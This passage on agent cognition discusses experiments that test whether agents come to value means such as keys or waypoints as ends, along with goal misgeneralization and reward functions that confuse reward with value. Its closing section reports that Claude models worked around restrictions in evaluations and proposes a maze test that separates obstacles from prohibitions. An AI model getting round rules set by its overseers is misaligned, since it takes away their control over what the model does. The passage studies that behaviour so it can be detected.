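A shortcut can also test whether an agent has come to treat a means as an end. During training, the agent has to fetch a key to unlock the door to food, and the trip takes six moves. The experimenter then opens a new path that takes three moves and needs no key, and lets the agent see where it leads. If food is the agent's only goal, it should now ignore the key.

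If the agent still fetches the key when a new path leads to the food without it, the key may have become a goal in itself. Alternatively, the agent may be repeating its old route out of habit, or it may not know that the new path leads to the food. The experimenter can separate these explanations by keeping the new path open and testing copies of the agent with the key in its usual room, with the key visibly moved to another room, and with no key at all.

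| Explanation | Key in its usual room | Key in another room | No key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only wants the food | Takes the new path | Takes the new path | Takes the new path |
| The key has become a goal | Fetches the key | Goes to the key's new room | Takes the new path |
| Habit | Follows the old route | Goes to the key's old room | Goes to the key's old room |
| The agent does not know the new path | Fetches the key | Goes to the key's new room | Searches for the key or another way |

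Moving the key shows whether the agent is acting out of habit, and removing it separates an agent that wants the key from one that thinks the key is still needed. The result can be harder to interpret if the agent doubts that the new path will stay open, because the key is then a useful backup. The agent should therefore first have several chances to see that the path stays open.

Fetching the key must also require a longer trip. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the food is worth 0.81 by the new path and 0.59 by the old route. If the agent reaches the key on its second move, it should take the longer old route only if the key is worth more than about 0.24 to it, or roughly a quarter as much as the food. By varying the distance to the key, the experimenter can estimate how much the agent values it. In the earlier experiment with a useless key, both paths were equally short, so even a slight preference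 for the key could have explained why the language model agent picked it up.

Langosco and colleagues found a more harmful attraction to keys. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displayed in a corner of the screen. This looks more like pursuing keys than following a fixed route, although the experiment had no path that made keys unnecessary.

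An agent can also head for a waypoint without treating it as a goal in itself. Shamash and colleagues found that mice that started on the shelter's side of the removed wall did not run to where its edge had been. An experimenter can test an artificial agent similarly by starting it beyond the locked door, with the food nearby and the key behind it. An agent that goes back for the key probably values it for its own sake.

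The fault may lie in the reward instead of in what the agent learned from it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that mix up reward and value. A waypoint may have no reward of its own but a high value because it leads to one. If $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ the value of each state under the best policy, the faulty reward $\hat{r}$ is, apart from changes of scale,

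$$\hat{r}=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much the two are mixed up. They can get mixed up when a program learns a reward function from people's choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to.

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm a small mistake in the reward function can do in a world with three states. The agent waits a long time in an ordinary state, passes through a waypoint with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Going round the loop then earns about 9.8 per step. Now suppose a faulty reward function gives the waypoint 50 instead of −1. Under this function, staying at the waypoint earns 50 per step and going round earns only about 10, so the agent stays there and loses 1 per step in true reward.

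An agent trained on this faulty reward would maximize it by staying at the waypoint. The key-collecting agent had a correct reward function but learned to pursue something else. An experimenter who saw an agent fetch an unnecessary key would have to check the reward function to tell whether the reward was faulty or the agent had learned a different goal.

### When the barrier is a rule

In a detour test, an agent succeeds by going around a barrier. Outside the laboratory, a barrier may be there to keep the agent out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact. These cases were not maze tests and are not evidence about maps, but they show why the ability to get past an obstacle can be unwanted.

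A planner whose model records a forbidden passage only as closed will look for another route to the same place, just as it would after a rockfall. To respect the restriction, the agent also needs to know what the rule is meant to protect. For example, it may take a detour around a corridor that is closed for cleaning, but not if the rule forbids entering the room beyond by any route.

An experimenter can use two copies of the same maze to test whether an agent distinguishes an obstacle from a prohibition. In one, an obstacle blocks the usual corridor, and the agent should go round it. In the other, a notice at the same spot forbids entry to the goal room, and the agent should stop or ask for permission even though the second route is open. An agent that always goes round or always stops will pass only one of the tests.
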